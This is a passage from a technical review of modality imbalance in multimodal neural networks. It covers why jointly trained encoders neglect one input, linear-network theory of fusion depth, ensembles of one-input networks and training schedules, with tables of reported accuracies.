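B is a perfect predictor, but after joint training the part of the network that processes B is barely more confident than a guess. Its output still has the right sign, so blanking A would not lower accuracy on this noiseless task. With noisy inputs, such a weak signal could easily be lost.

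A also learns slightly less than it would have alone, and Wei and colleagues find the same in real networks. They prove that when the other input already favours the right label, the gradient reaching an encoder is smaller in a joint network than in a one-input network with the same features. When the other input favours a wrong label, the error and the gradient are larger instead. On CREMA-D, which has 7,442 clips of actors speaking with one of six emotions, they found that the gradient reaching the sound encoder fell rapidly after about 20 epochs.

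The next table gives their accuracies, in percent, for each input alone, its branch in the joint network, and the whole joint network. Kinetics-Sounds contains actions that people can both see and hear, and VGGSound contains 309 kinds of sound event.

| Dataset | Sound alone | Sound branch | Video alone | Video branch | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 62.2 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
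| Kinetics-Sounds | 48.7 | 43.4 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 64.5 |
| VGGSound | 45.1 | 43.2 | 30.7 | 20.6 | 47.9 |

All six branches did worse than networks trained on the same input alone, though the joint network beat both single-input networks on two of the datasets. To check that the features were poor rather than just unsuited to the classifier, Peng and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen encoders for VGGSound, as Du and colleagues did for action videos. Both encoders still did worse than encoders trained alone, and the gap was larger for video than for sound.

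The input that lowers the loss sooner in joint training dominates, and it may not be the one that would eventually predict best. On CREMA-D, the neglected input was the one that did better alone, which qualifies Peng and colleagues' claim that the better-performing modality dominates.

Small gradients are also sometimes confused with unequal ones. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the effect for a linear classifier on text and images and concludes that the image encoder's gradient shrinks towards zero relative to the text encoder's. But both gradients contain the same error, which cancels in their ratio, so in the example above the ratio is 3 to 1 at every step. *RollingQ* (2025) measured gradients in multimodal transformers on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds and found a pattern much closer to this, in which both encoders' gradients fell with the loss and the weaker input's never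 overtook the other's. The slower encoder falls behind while the error is large, and once the error is small, neither encoder gets enough training for the slower one to catch up.

### When the error doesn't disappear

The shared error can leave an encoder with little gradient only if the other input makes that error small. In the AND task, the answer is "yes" if the picture has a circle and x1 > x2, so a picture with a circle doesn't determine the answer. For those cases, a network that has learned a general rule using only the picture can do no better than predict a probability of one half. The error therefore stays large, and the table encoder keeps getting a strong gradient.

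A flexible network can also memorise its training data. Each noisy picture in the circle task is different, so a large enough image encoder could learn the label of each one individually. The training error would then vanish even where the circle doesn't determine the label, and the table encoder would stop learning. This connects the shared-loss explanation to the overfitting that Wang and colleagues describe, because memorising one input can remove the training error that the network needs to learn from the other.

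Recent papers often describe the problem as built into joint training. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) calls imbalance a structural property of joint optimisation, and *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) calls it a structural consequence of a shared objective. *SiMO* (2026) calls imbalance largely inevitable when the needed information is easier to extract from one sensor. Its jointly trained object detector did worse with a camera and LiDAR (laser distance measurements) than with LiDAR alone.

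The shared error is built into joint training, but the harm it does varies. In the comparison by Huang, Wu and Yang, plain joint training with concatenated features was more accurate than the best single input on five of six datasets. The exception was a set of tweets, on which joint training scored 70.1% and text alone scored 73.7%. These results don't rule out neglect of an input, because a joint network can beat every one-input network and still have poorly trained encoders. They do show that joint training doesn't usually do worse than the best single input.

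### Greedy learning

If early learning speed determines which input a network uses, the speed for each input should predict how much the network later relies on that input. Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with connected branches, like the one for hand gestures. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the final prediction is their average.

Their conditional utilization rate measures how much one branch's accuracy depends on signals from the other modality. For a network that uses colour and depth images,

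*u(depth | colour) = (accuracy of the colour branch with depth signals − its accuracy without them) / its accuracy with them*

"Without" again means that the signals are replaced by their average. Measured this way, the rates in the hand-gesture network were 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The difference between the two rates measures the imbalance and lies between −1 and 1.

A difference of zero between the two rates can have several causes. In a perfect XOR network where each branch depends on the other, each branch's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% without the exchange, so both rates would be 0.5. If both inputs contain the answer and each branch uses only its own, both rates are 0. Neither network is imbalanced by this measure, though only the XOR network combines its inputs.

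The rates need test accuracies, which makes them impractical to monitor during training. Wu and colleagues therefore define a substitute, the conditional learning speed:

*s(depth | colour) = log( updates to the layers that bring depth into the colour branch / updates to the colour branch's own layers )*

Each update is measured as the squared size of the gradient divided by the squared size of the weights, and both totals sum these values from the start of training. A high value means the colour branch is learning faster from depth than from its own input.

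The researchers trained 80 networks on digits, 27 on three-dimensional objects and 60 on hand gestures, varying the learning rate and random starting weights. Each example in the digit task has a coloured and a grey picture of a digit. The colour strongly predicts the digit in the training data but not in the validation data. The object task uses front and rear views of objects from the ModelNet40 dataset, and the gesture task uses colour and depth videos of 25 gestures.

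Many networks were strongly imbalanced. Ignoring the sign, the average imbalance was about 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for objects and 0.4 for gestures. As a control, the team replaced one input with a copy of the other, and the signed average was then about zero. This shows that neither side of the network had a built-in advantage. Individual networks could still have been imbalanced, because those that favour opposite copies cancel out in the average.

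The learning speeds had much the same distribution as the utilization rates, which supports the hypothesis but does not prove that speed causes reliance. Wu and colleagues also added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, to the object networks, and stronger penalties produced more imbalance. Because this penalty favours fewer active weights, it would discourage a network from learning to reach the same answer from each input separately.

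They then tried to change the speeds directly. After a normal first epoch, their algorithm compares the two speeds and, if they differ by more than a set amount, takes several rebalancing steps. In these steps, the branch for the slower input receives an average instead of the current fusion signals, so it has to learn from its own input. They also tried choosing between normal and rebalancing steps at random. The accuracies are in percent.

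| Task | Best single input | Plain joint training | Random rebalancing | Guided rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.1 | 45.3 | 74.1 | 91.0 |
| Objects | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Gestures, random start | 77.6 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Gestures, pretrained start | 79.0 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 83.8 |

The digit result is the clearest evidence that joint training can settle on an unreliable input. A network that used only the coloured picture scored 41%, and one that used only the grey picture scored 99%, but a network trained on both with plain joint training scored barely more than 41%. However, the team designed this dataset so that colour would mislead a network.

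The results on real data are weaker. On the object task, random rebalancing did as well as guided rebalancing, so measuring the speeds did not improve accuracy further. On the gesture task, the gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points were within the variation across three runs, and the average imbalance fell only from about 0.4 to 0.3. Plain joint training also beat the best single input on both real tasks.

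Each branch of these networks has its own loss, and training minimises the sum, whereas Peng and colleagues' networks train on one shared loss. But a branch can lower its loss either by learning from its own input or by using signals from the other branch. If those signals become useful sooner, they reduce the error that the branch's own encoder would have learned from. The conditional utilization rate is still in use; *MILES* (2025), for example, calculates it after every epoch and adjusts the learning rate of the dominant modality.

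### A random head start

Chance can also determine which input gets ahead during training. In *Modality Competition*, Huang and colleagues prove this for a simple network with two modalities. Each modality's encoder has one layer of trained weights, which start as small random numbers, and a fixed output layer adds up the encoders' features.

There are *K* classes, and each class has its own pattern in each modality. In most examples both patterns are strong. The modality 1 pattern is too weak to identify the class in a small share μ₁ of examples, and the modality 2 pattern is too weak in a small share μ₂. A network trained on modality 1 alone learns all of that modality's patterns and fits every training example, and its error rate on new examples is about μ₁.

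The joint network also fits every training example, but for each class only one encoder learns its pattern early. The other encoder's match to its own pattern stays near its random starting level until the loss has almost converged. Which encoder learns early depends on the strength of the patterns and on how well the starting weights match them. A much stronger pattern is more likely to be learned early, but the weaker one always has some chance.

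Small initial differences between encoders can become large because their learning accelerates. While the match between an encoder's weights and a pattern is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its square or a higher power. Suppose the rate is exactly the square and two encoders start with matches of 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.083, so a lead of about 11% has become twelvefold. If both had started at a tenth of those values, the final lead would be more than a hundredfold. If growth were proportional to the match itself, the lead would have stayed at about 11%.

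The joint network's test error is roughly *p*₁μ₁ + *p*₂μ₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the modalities' chances of winning. With μ₁ = 1%, μ₂ = 4% and equal chances, the error is about 2.5%, worse than the 1% from modality 1 alone. A network that learned both patterns could do much better than one trained on either modality alone, provided the two patterns are rarely weak in the same example.

The proof supports the idea of a single dominant modality less than the paper's title suggests. The modalities compete separately for each class, so one network could recognise some classes from text and others from images. For the encoder that fails to learn good features, the theorem guarantees a test error of at least 1/*K*, which Huang and colleagues describe as almost random guessing. With ten classes, that bound is 10%, the error expected from failing on a single class, whereas random guessing would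 give 90%.

In an experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero after joint training on classes such as "fabric" and "business", which an image-only network had sometimes recognised.

The proof covers a much simpler network than those used in practice, with shallow encoders, no pretrained weights and an output layer that stays fixed, though Huang and colleagues say the argument extends to a trained output layer. It also assumes that each modality has a pattern for every class, so no class depends on an interaction between modalities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to XOR, where neither input has a pattern of its own that the network could learn first. The next section covers a separate theory of linear networks that gives the length of the phase in which a network learns from one input.

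Tang and colleagues extend the proof to encoders that are partly trained before they are joined. Again, the encoders' state when joined determines which input wins the competition, and training one encoder too much beforehand can reverse the winner. On CREMA-D, they trained the sound encoder separately for 5 epochs and varied the separate training of the video encoder. Increasing the video training from 1 epoch to 100 raised the joint network's final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. This fits the theory, but the video encoder also received far more training in total, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

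### The proof that more inputs help

A year before *Modality Competition*, two of its five authors had helped to prove a result that seems to contradict it. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, showed that a network with more modalities can learn features closer to the true ones and so make better predictions. According to their analysis, an extra modality is worth adding if

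*improvement in training loss ≥ √(C₂/m) − √(C₁/m)*

where *m* is the number of training examples, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ measure how complex the model is before and after the addition. The right-hand side is the cost of having more to learn, and it shrinks as the data grow. In their experiment on recognising emotions from 13,200 training examples, text alone scored 49.9%, and text, video and sound together scored 53.9%.

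The 2021 theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit, and the paper explicitly leaves optimisation aside. The 2022 theorem instead follows gradient descent step by step and shows that it can end at a network that fits the training data perfectly but has learned only some of the patterns. The better network exists, as the 2021 result suggests, but the training error does not direct gradient descent towards it.

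### Unequal confidence

Joint training may not be the only cause of dominance. Huang, Wu and Yang argue that part of it comes from unequal confidence, which is already present when each input has its own network. Suppose a sound model gives "sad" a probability of 90% and "angry" 10%, while a video model gives "sad" 40% and "angry" 60%. Averaging the two gives "sad" 65%, so the combined prediction matches that of the more confident sound model.

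To find out where the difference comes from, they compared the direction of weight change that lowers the classification loss with the direction that makes the predictions more certain. On CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds, the two directions tended to agree for sound and were almost unrelated for video, so learning to classify also made the sound model more confident but did much less to raise the video model's confidence. The pattern was the same in one-input and joint training, so competition between encoders can't be its only cause.

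Their theory also suggests a problem with measuring learning by gradient size, as the conditional learning speed does. If an input leaves the label ambiguous, the gradient on each small batch of examples can stay large even after the model has learned all it can from that input. On AND, a picture with a circle goes with "yes" half the time. A picture-only model that correctly predicts one half still has an error of one half on every such example. These errors cancel out over the whole dataset but not within each batch, so the weights keep changing without the model improving.

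Low confidence is the right response in that case, so a gap in confidence is a fault only when the confidence doesn't match the accuracy. Huang, Wu and Yang found the gap on CREMA-D in both correctly and incorrectly classified clips, and they take this as a sign that confidence was too high for sound and too low for video.

Huang, Wu and Yang call sound the strong modality on CREMA-D because sound alone scored 63.2% and video alone scored 45.8%. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, video was the stronger input at 68.2%, although both teams used the same type of encoder. Video is also ahead in Huang, Wu and Yang's own results on mean average precision, by 68.6 to 58.8. Which input is stronger can therefore depend on the training settings and the choice of score, so a method that decides in advance which input to hold back could pick the wrong one.

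## Does it matter where in the network the inputs are joined?

Most of the networks in which researchers found neglected encoders join their inputs only in the last layers. Joining the inputs earlier lets them share more of the network. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe worked out how this choice affects joint training.

Their theory covers linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Such a network outputs a weighted sum of the inputs A and B, no matter how many layers it has or where it joins them. All of these networks can therefore reach the same best solution, so any difference between them must come from training. The theory doesn't cover interactions between A and B, such as XOR, because a linear network can't compute them.

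Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that an early-fusion network learns both inputs at almost the same time. With intermediate or late fusion, the network learns one input, stalls while it is in effect a one-input model, and then learns the other.

### Why training stalls

The smallest late-fusion network of this kind has two weights in a row for each input:

*prediction = a₁a₂A + b₁b₂B*

Training starts with all four weights close to zero. Each step changes *b₁* in proportion to *b₂* and *b₂* in proportion to *b₁*, so neither changes much while both are tiny. If both were exactly zero, they would never change.

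Suppose the network has already learned the best weight for A, and *b₁* and *b₂* are still zero. Training would then change none of the weights, even though the loss would fall if *b₁* and *b₂* grew together. This is called a saddle point because, like a mountain pass, it is level but slopes down in some directions. A real network starts with small weights rather than zeros, so it passes near the saddle point, slows down, and eventually moves away. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same stepwise movement in linear networks with a single input.

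In an early-fusion network, the two inputs share the second weight:

*prediction = s(a₁A + b₁B)*

Each step now changes *b₁* by an amount proportional to *s*. Learning A makes *s* large, so *b₁* immediately starts growing quickly. The network has no saddle point at which it uses A alone.

### How long the delay lasts

While the weights are small, they grow exponentially. The growth rate for an input is the average product of that input and the target. Because all quantities here have an average of zero, this product measures how closely the two vary together. If A and B are uncorrelated, the ratio of learning times is the ratio of these rates.

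In an example from Zhang and colleagues, A has a variance of 9, B has a variance of 1, and the target is A + 4B.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 |
| True weight | 1 | 4 |
| Growth rate (variance × weight) | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution to the target's variance (variance × weight²) | 9 | 16 |

A late-fusion network takes 9/4 = 2.25 times as long to learn B as to learn A, although B contributes more to the target. If each weight starts at 0.001, then by the time A's weights have grown a thousandfold, B's have grown only about 21-fold. The product of B's weights is then about 0.0005, and it needs to reach 4. Once the network has learned A, 16/25 of the target's variance is still unexplained, compared with 9/25 if it had learned B first.

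Zhang and colleagues call this a "superficial modality preference" because the network first learns whichever input it can learn faster, even if the other would reduce the loss more.

A change of units alone can reverse the preference. Recording A in units three times as large divides its values by three, which reduces its variance to 1 and raises its true weight to 3. The growth rates are now 3 for A and 4 for B, so the network learns B first, although the data contain the same information. For two uncorrelated numbers, giving both the same variance is enough to make the network start with the one that contributes more. Hyakuda and Jing's typing experiment had a similar problem with units, but in a network with a single shared stream.

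### Correlated inputs

If the inputs are correlated, learning A also changes how fast the network learns B. For two single numbers, the ratio is

*t*(B) / *t*(A) = 1 + (*c*(A) − *c*(B)) / | *c*(B) − *c*(A) × *c*(AB) / *v*(A) |

where *t* is the time at which the network learns an input, *c*(A) and *c*(B) are the growth rates from the table, *c*(AB) is the average product of A and B, and *v*(A) is the variance of A. The expression between the vertical bars measures how closely B varies with the part of the target that A leaves unexplained. If A already accounts for most of what B could add, little error is left to drive learning from B. For inputs that are lists of numbers, the same formula holds with the lengths of vectors in place of single values.

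Suppose the target is A + B, where A has variance 4 and B has variance 1. The ratio is 4 if the inputs are uncorrelated, 5 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 17 at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, one input is a multiple of the other, so the denominator is zero and the network never learns B, like the model that had two copies of the answer and used only one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger correlation prolongs the one-input phase. This holds for their target A + B, whether the correlation is positive or negative, but not for every target. With the target A + 4B from the table, a correlation of 0.5 raises the ratio from 2.25 to about 4.2, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to about 1.2. When the correlation is negative, high values of A tend to come with low values of B, so A predicts the target much less well. A's growth rate falls from 9 to 3, while B's falls only from 4 to 2.5.

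Correlation between the inputs also distorts the weights during the stall. With the target A + B, variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the weight for A settles at 1.25 instead of 1, because A partly predicts B. The weight falls to 1 once the network learns B. Anyone who inspected the network before then would overestimate how much A matters.

### Joining the inputs at different depths

A deeper network can join its inputs at any of several layers. The next table shows what the formulas of Zhang and colleagues give for a four-layer linear network with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and 1, a target equal to their sum, and starting weights of size 0.1.

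| Layer that joins the inputs | Time to learn B / time to learn A |
|---|---|
| 1 (early fusion) | about 1 |
| 2 | about 1.2 |
| 3 | about 1.7 |
| 4 (late fusion) | 4 |

The pattern comes from the layers after the join. When the network learns A, the weights in those shared layers grow, which speeds up learning in the encoder for B. This speedup is larger when the inputs share more layers. In late fusion the inputs share no layers, so the ratio is the same as in the two-layer network, however deep the encoders are.

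For intermediate fusion, the ratio also depends on the starting weights. If they are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio for a join at layer 3 falls to about 1.1. It falls even though the stall lasts longer, because the time before the network learns anything grows even more.

### When the delay becomes permanent

A linear late-fusion network eventually learns to use both inputs correctly if it has enough data and training time, so the delay only lengthens training. When data are scarce, the delay can become permanent.

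Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two inputs of 50 numbers each, with some noise in the target. With 700 training examples, early and late fusion both had lower final error on new data than the best one-input network. The two designs behaved differently when there were only 70 examples, fewer than the 100 weights the network effectively has to determine.

The early-fusion network learned both inputs in one step. Its error on new data fell, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Stopping training when this error was lowest, a common practice called early stopping, gave a network that used both inputs and outperformed a one-input network.

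The late-fusion network learned the faster input first and then stalled. During the stall it began to fit the noise in that input, so its error on new data rose even though its training loss was almost flat. Early stopping therefore ended training before the network had learned the second input. If training continued long enough for the network to learn the second input, it had already overfitted to the first and could perform worse than a one-input network.

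This adds timing to the explanation by Wang and colleagues, who attributed the poor performance of joint networks to inputs that overfit at different rates. Here, one input overfits because the network learns from the other only later.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

The networks people use have nonlinear units, most often ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on linear targets. Learning took about twice as long as in linear networks, but the ratios of learning times closely matched the formula.

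They then used examples that each contained two pictures of handwritten digits. In 60% of examples they covered the second picture with noise, in 20% they covered the first, and in the rest they left both clean. They recorded when a network first reached 50% accuracy from each picture alone, with a blank in place of the other. The table gives the later time divided by the earlier one, averaged over five runs.

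| Layer that joins the inputs | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The trend agrees with the theory, but it is much weaker in convolutional networks, which people use more often for pictures. In those networks, joining the inputs at any of the first three layers made almost no difference. Some of the delay could also reflect how a partly trained network responds to the blank pictures used in the test, which are unfamiliar to it. The experiment measures when a network becomes able to use each picture, not how much it relies on either at the end of training.

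Early fusion can also do worse than late fusion. In another test, input A was a single number and input B was a pair of values, each +1 or −1. The target was A plus the XOR of the two values in B. Late-fusion ReLU networks learned this every time. Early-fusion networks had trouble learning the XOR, and when A varied widely they could get stuck using A alone. The XOR depends only on B, so a separate encoder for B can learn it without interference from A. In an early-fusion network, the first layer's weights shifted towards A, which was easier to learn, and lost the directions needed for the XOR.

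Zhang and colleagues suggest that the depth at which the inputs are joined is a compromise. Sharing more layers helps the slower input catch up, but longer separate encoders are better at extracting difficult features from each input.

### Experiments with early fusion

Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020) argued for early fusion before this theory appeared, in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They took the idea from neuroscience research finding that the brain starts combining sight and hearing early in processing. They trained networks to recognise a digit from a picture of it and a recording of someone saying it, with noise added to both. One network joined the two inputs in its first layer, one in its second, and one only in its final, fully connected layers.

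The network that joined the inputs in its first layer did at least as well as the one that joined them last at every noise level tested. It also beat the network that joined them in the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. The later-fusion networks were copies of the full design with some weights fixed at zero, so early fusion may have done better partly because it had more connections to train.

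Barnum and colleagues infer that early fusion encourages a network to use both inputs, but accuracy alone can't establish this. Another of their experiments shows that early fusion doesn't guarantee that a network will use both. They trained 16 networks with different amounts of noise and tested each on 100 combinations of noise levels. Networks trained on clear pictures and noisy sound kept the same accuracy however noisy the sound became, so they depended mainly on the pictures even though they used early fusion. For their main comparison, Barnum and colleagues chose noise levels at which both inputs would contribute about equally.

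*Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a review for neuroscientists, still cites the finding that early fusion in convolutional networks improves accuracy and robustness to noise. But results on other tasks are mixed. In *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which labels the regions of drone images from colour and depth, late fusion scored higher on synthetic images (68.4 vs. 63.5) and early fusion on real ones (47.8 vs. 25.6).

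Many comparisons also change more than where the inputs are joined. In *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026), early fusion of tissue slides, gene activity and brain scans scored 0.854, and late fusion scored 0.804. The late version gave all three inputs equal weight, which diluted the strong signal from gene activity. That weighting may explain the gap better than the depth of the join.

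Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*, note that controlled comparisons of fusion methods are rare. They compared seven methods for recognising household activities, using the same three encoders for motion, sound and humidity. The best method, a gate that weights each input separately for every example, scored 0.82. The published baseline for the dataset, which concatenates the features, scored 0.76. Both join features at the same stage, so how a network joins its inputs can matter, as well as where.

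Early fusion also isn't always practical. Mohamady and colleagues note that it assumes the inputs have the same scale and timing, which is rarely true of different sensors. In the circle task, there is no obvious way to line up ten numbers from a table with 40,000 pixels.

### Ensembles of one-input networks

In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) recommend training a separate network on each input and averaging the scores for each class, which looks like the opposite of early fusion. They compare this ensemble with a joint network that uses the same encoders but concatenates their features and passes them to one linear layer.

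The joint network and the "fusion-free" ensemble both add up one score from each encoder, so they can represent exactly the same functions. Both are late fusion if the term describes only where the inputs are joined. The ensemble differs only in that its encoders are not trained jointly.

Burenko and Vetrov controlled the strength of each input by building artificial tasks from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the photographs into separate pools and treated each pool as one modality. Each example in the three-input task has three photographs of the same class, one from each pool. Any one of them could in principle determine the label. An input with a small pool is weak because a network trained on few photographs doesn't generalise well.

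The table gives accuracies in percent. The strong input is the one with the largest pool.

| Share of photographs in each pool | Strong input's encoder, jointly trained | Same input, trained alone | Whole joint network | Ensemble, one network per input | Ensemble, three networks on the strong input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 96% | 5.2 | 74.3 | 12.4 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| 1%, 30%, 69% | 6.1 | 71.9 | 10.7 | 80.9 | 75.1 |
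| 10%, 10%, 80% | 42.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| 33%, 33%, 34% | 52.5 | 65.1 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 66.8 |

Whenever one pool held only 1% of the photographs, the strong input's encoder scored between 2.6% and 7.4% inside the joint network, while a network trained on that input alone scored between 71.9% and 74.4%.

Burenko and Vetrov attribute this to the joint network reaching zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features. In the first row, each photograph in the smallest pool appears about 96 times as often as each one in the largest, so the network can memorise it quickly and the shared error disappears. The joint network's accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.7% when the second input had ten times as many photographs.

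Each encoder was scored by passing its features through its own part of the joint network's final layer. A newly trained classifier might have extracted more information from those features, but it could not change the accuracy of the whole joint network, which was about 60 points below that of a single network on the strong input.

The differences are much smaller when the pools are similar in size. In the last row, each jointly trained encoder is still over 12 points worse than a network trained alone, but the joint network scores 87.1% and the ensemble is only 4 points ahead. An ensemble with one network per input isn't always the best choice when some inputs are weak. In the first row, three networks on the strong input beat it by 11 points, because an average suffers when two of its three members are poor. Burenko and Vetrov propose choosing the number of networks for each input in inverse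 proportion to its validation loss. With larger ensembles, this usually produces a mixture that includes the weaker inputs.

In CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing emotions, no actor appeared in both the training and test sets. The joint network scored 56.7%, two video networks scored 62.8%, and one video network with one sound network scored 71.1%. Part of this gap may come from the training schedule, since the video networks trained for 256 epochs and the joint network for only 64. On ImageNet, the schedules were the same.

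### Does earlier fusion close the gap?

If late fusion causes the problem, joining the inputs earlier should help. Burenko and Vetrov tested this by adding connections between the encoders. On CREMA-D, this raised the joint network's accuracy from 56.7% to at most 58.9%. They also tested a two-input task made in the same way from CIFAR-100, a smaller set of pictures, with 5% of the pictures in one pool and 95% in the other. The joint network's accuracy was 34.0% without connections, 35.3% with connections at one depth, and 33.6% with connections at two depths. Two networks trained on the strong input scored 78.5%.

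Transformers gained more in some cases. On ImageNet with pools of 3% and 97%, connections between the encoders raised accuracy from 37.3% to between 43.8% and 49.2%. With pools of 33% and 67%, the connections lowered accuracy slightly.

These are weak tests of the linear theory's advice. The first type of connection appears only in the later stages of the encoders. The transformers' connections have adjustable gates that let through less than 1% of the signal at first, so these networks are very close to late fusion early in training, when one input gets ahead.

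Burenko and Vetrov also tested true early fusion, stacking the pixels of both pictures and giving them to a single network, but they report results only for its combination with one-input networks. On CIFAR-100 with equal pools, this combination scored 88.0%, compared with 85.9% for an ensemble of the same size. With pools of 5% and 95%, it scored 74.8%, compared with 81.0% for the ensemble. So early fusion may be worth adding when both inputs are strong, but the experiment doesn't show how well it works alone.

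### Protecting the stronger input

Fusion can also do harm when the encoders are already trained and can no longer compete. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) classified 2,407 videos of people performing humorous lines into five styles of humour. It used frozen encoders for the words, sound and video, and trained only the layers after them.

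Mutual attention, a common way to join such features, updates each input's features with a weighted mixture of features from the others. Kenneth and colleagues suspected that this damages a strong input by mixing in weaker ones. In their alternative, inverted asymmetric fusion, the strongest input's features pass unchanged to a frozen copy of its own classifier, and only the weaker inputs receive information from the others. A gate then weights each input's scores separately for every example. Before fusion, the models for the weaker inputs are also trained to imitate the predictions of the strongest input's model.

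The table gives accuracies in percent for their better text encoder with two different video encoders.

| Method | With VideoMAE | With PE-Core |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Concatenated features | 64.3 | 76.3 |
| Averaged predictions | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Mutual attention | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| Inverted asymmetric fusion | 76.9 | 78.1 |

Kenneth and colleagues call concatenating features early fusion, but it is intermediate fusion in the sense that it joins features rather than raw inputs. Averaging predictions from the separate inputs, which is close to what Burenko and Vetrov recommend, did worse than text alone in both columns. Video alone scored at most 46%, so this may be another case in which weak predictions make the average less accurate.

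To see how mutual attention affects the text, the team scored each input's pathway through the network separately. With VideoMAE, the text pathway fell from 74.9% to 56.4%, which they call "strong-modality collapse". But the video pathway scored 67.4%, although VideoMAE alone reached only 41%. Mutual attention had probably carried information from the text into the video pathway, so some of what the text pathway lost may have moved elsewhere in the network. The network's overall accuracy was only 2.5 points below that of text alone. Kenneth and colleagues also acknowledge that their fixed classifier tests whether the old decision boundary still works, not whether the information is still recoverable.

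Under inverted asymmetric fusion, the text pathway stays at exactly 74.9% because its features and classifier are frozen, so this score isn't evidence for the method. The accuracy of the whole network is better evidence. With PE-Core, the network was more accurate than mutual attention in all five divisions of the data. On a second dataset, about humour in talks, it averaged 69.7% over five runs, compared with 68.9% for a single run of mutual attention. On the MUStARD sarcasm clips, the differences were not significant, and mutual attention scored slightly higher in one of four configurations.

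### Fusing early and not fusing

Fusing early and not fusing at all both address the same failure, which occurs when a network trains separate encoders on a shared loss. Early fusion keeps the shared loss but makes the inputs share layers, so learning to use one input helps the network learn to use the other. An ensemble keeps the encoders separate and gives each its own loss, so neither can reduce the error that the other learns from. The two remedies differ in which tasks they can solve.

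To see the difference in the circle tasks, suppose one perfectly trained model receives only the picture and another only the table. For AND, the picture model gives "yes" a probability of one half if there is a circle and zero if there isn't. The table model does the same depending on whether x1 > x2. For XOR, both models always give "yes" a probability of one half.

| Circle | x1 > x2 | Average for AND | Correct for AND | Average for XOR | Correct for XOR |
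|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no | 0.5 | no |
| no | yes | 0.25 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.25 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | no |

On AND, the average is highest when the answer is "yes". This probability is too low, at one half for a certain "yes", but a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 makes every answer correct. On XOR, the average is the same in all four cases, so the ensemble can't beat chance. Adding more networks or training another classifier on the two predictions wouldn't help, because the predictions contain no information about the label.

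Joint training with late fusion also fails on XOR if the network only adds up the scores from each input. The network needs a nonlinear layer after the join, as in the circle network. A designer can train the encoders separately and add this layer afterwards, so the order of training is a separate choice from where the inputs are joined.

We can learn little about tasks of this kind from either body of evidence. The linear theory excludes interactions, and in Burenko and Vetrov's artificial three-photograph tasks, any one photograph is enough by itself. Their closest test is Hateful Memes, where the joint network scored 72.4% and beat the ensembles. But its text encoder alone scored 72.2%, and its final layer can only add the scores from the two inputs, so the gain can't have come from an interaction between picture and caption.

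## How do end-to-end, sequential and hybrid training change which input is used?

Malafaia and colleagues built their circle tasks partly to test how training changes which input a network uses. They always joined the picture and table features at the same place in the network, but trained the network in six ways. Because they knew the rule behind every label, a score clearly above the highest possible with one input proves that the network uses both.

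### Six training schedules

End-to-end training adjusts the picture encoder, the table encoder and the fusion part together from the start. The other five schedules begin by training at least one encoder separately.

One way to train an encoder is as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the picture from the list. The team kept the compressing half as the picture encoder. This training uses no labels, so the list describes whatever helps with reconstruction, whether or not it matters for the task. The other way is to train a picture-only model and a table-only model on the task's labels and keep their encoders.

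| Schedule | Trained first | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Nothing | Train everything |
| Sequential, autoencoder | Picture encoder | Freeze it and train the rest |
| Delayed unfreezing, autoencoder | Picture encoder | Freeze it for 15 epochs, then train everything |
| Sequential, one-input models | Both encoders | Freeze both and train the fusion part |
| Hybrid, autoencoder | Picture encoder | Train everything |
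| Hybrid, one-input models | Both encoders | Train everything |

Malafaia and colleagues count delayed unfreezing as sequential training, but it is a form of hybrid training because it ends by training the whole network. Even end-to-end training gives the image encoder an advantage in their study, because it started as a pretrained ResNet and the table encoder was not pretrained.

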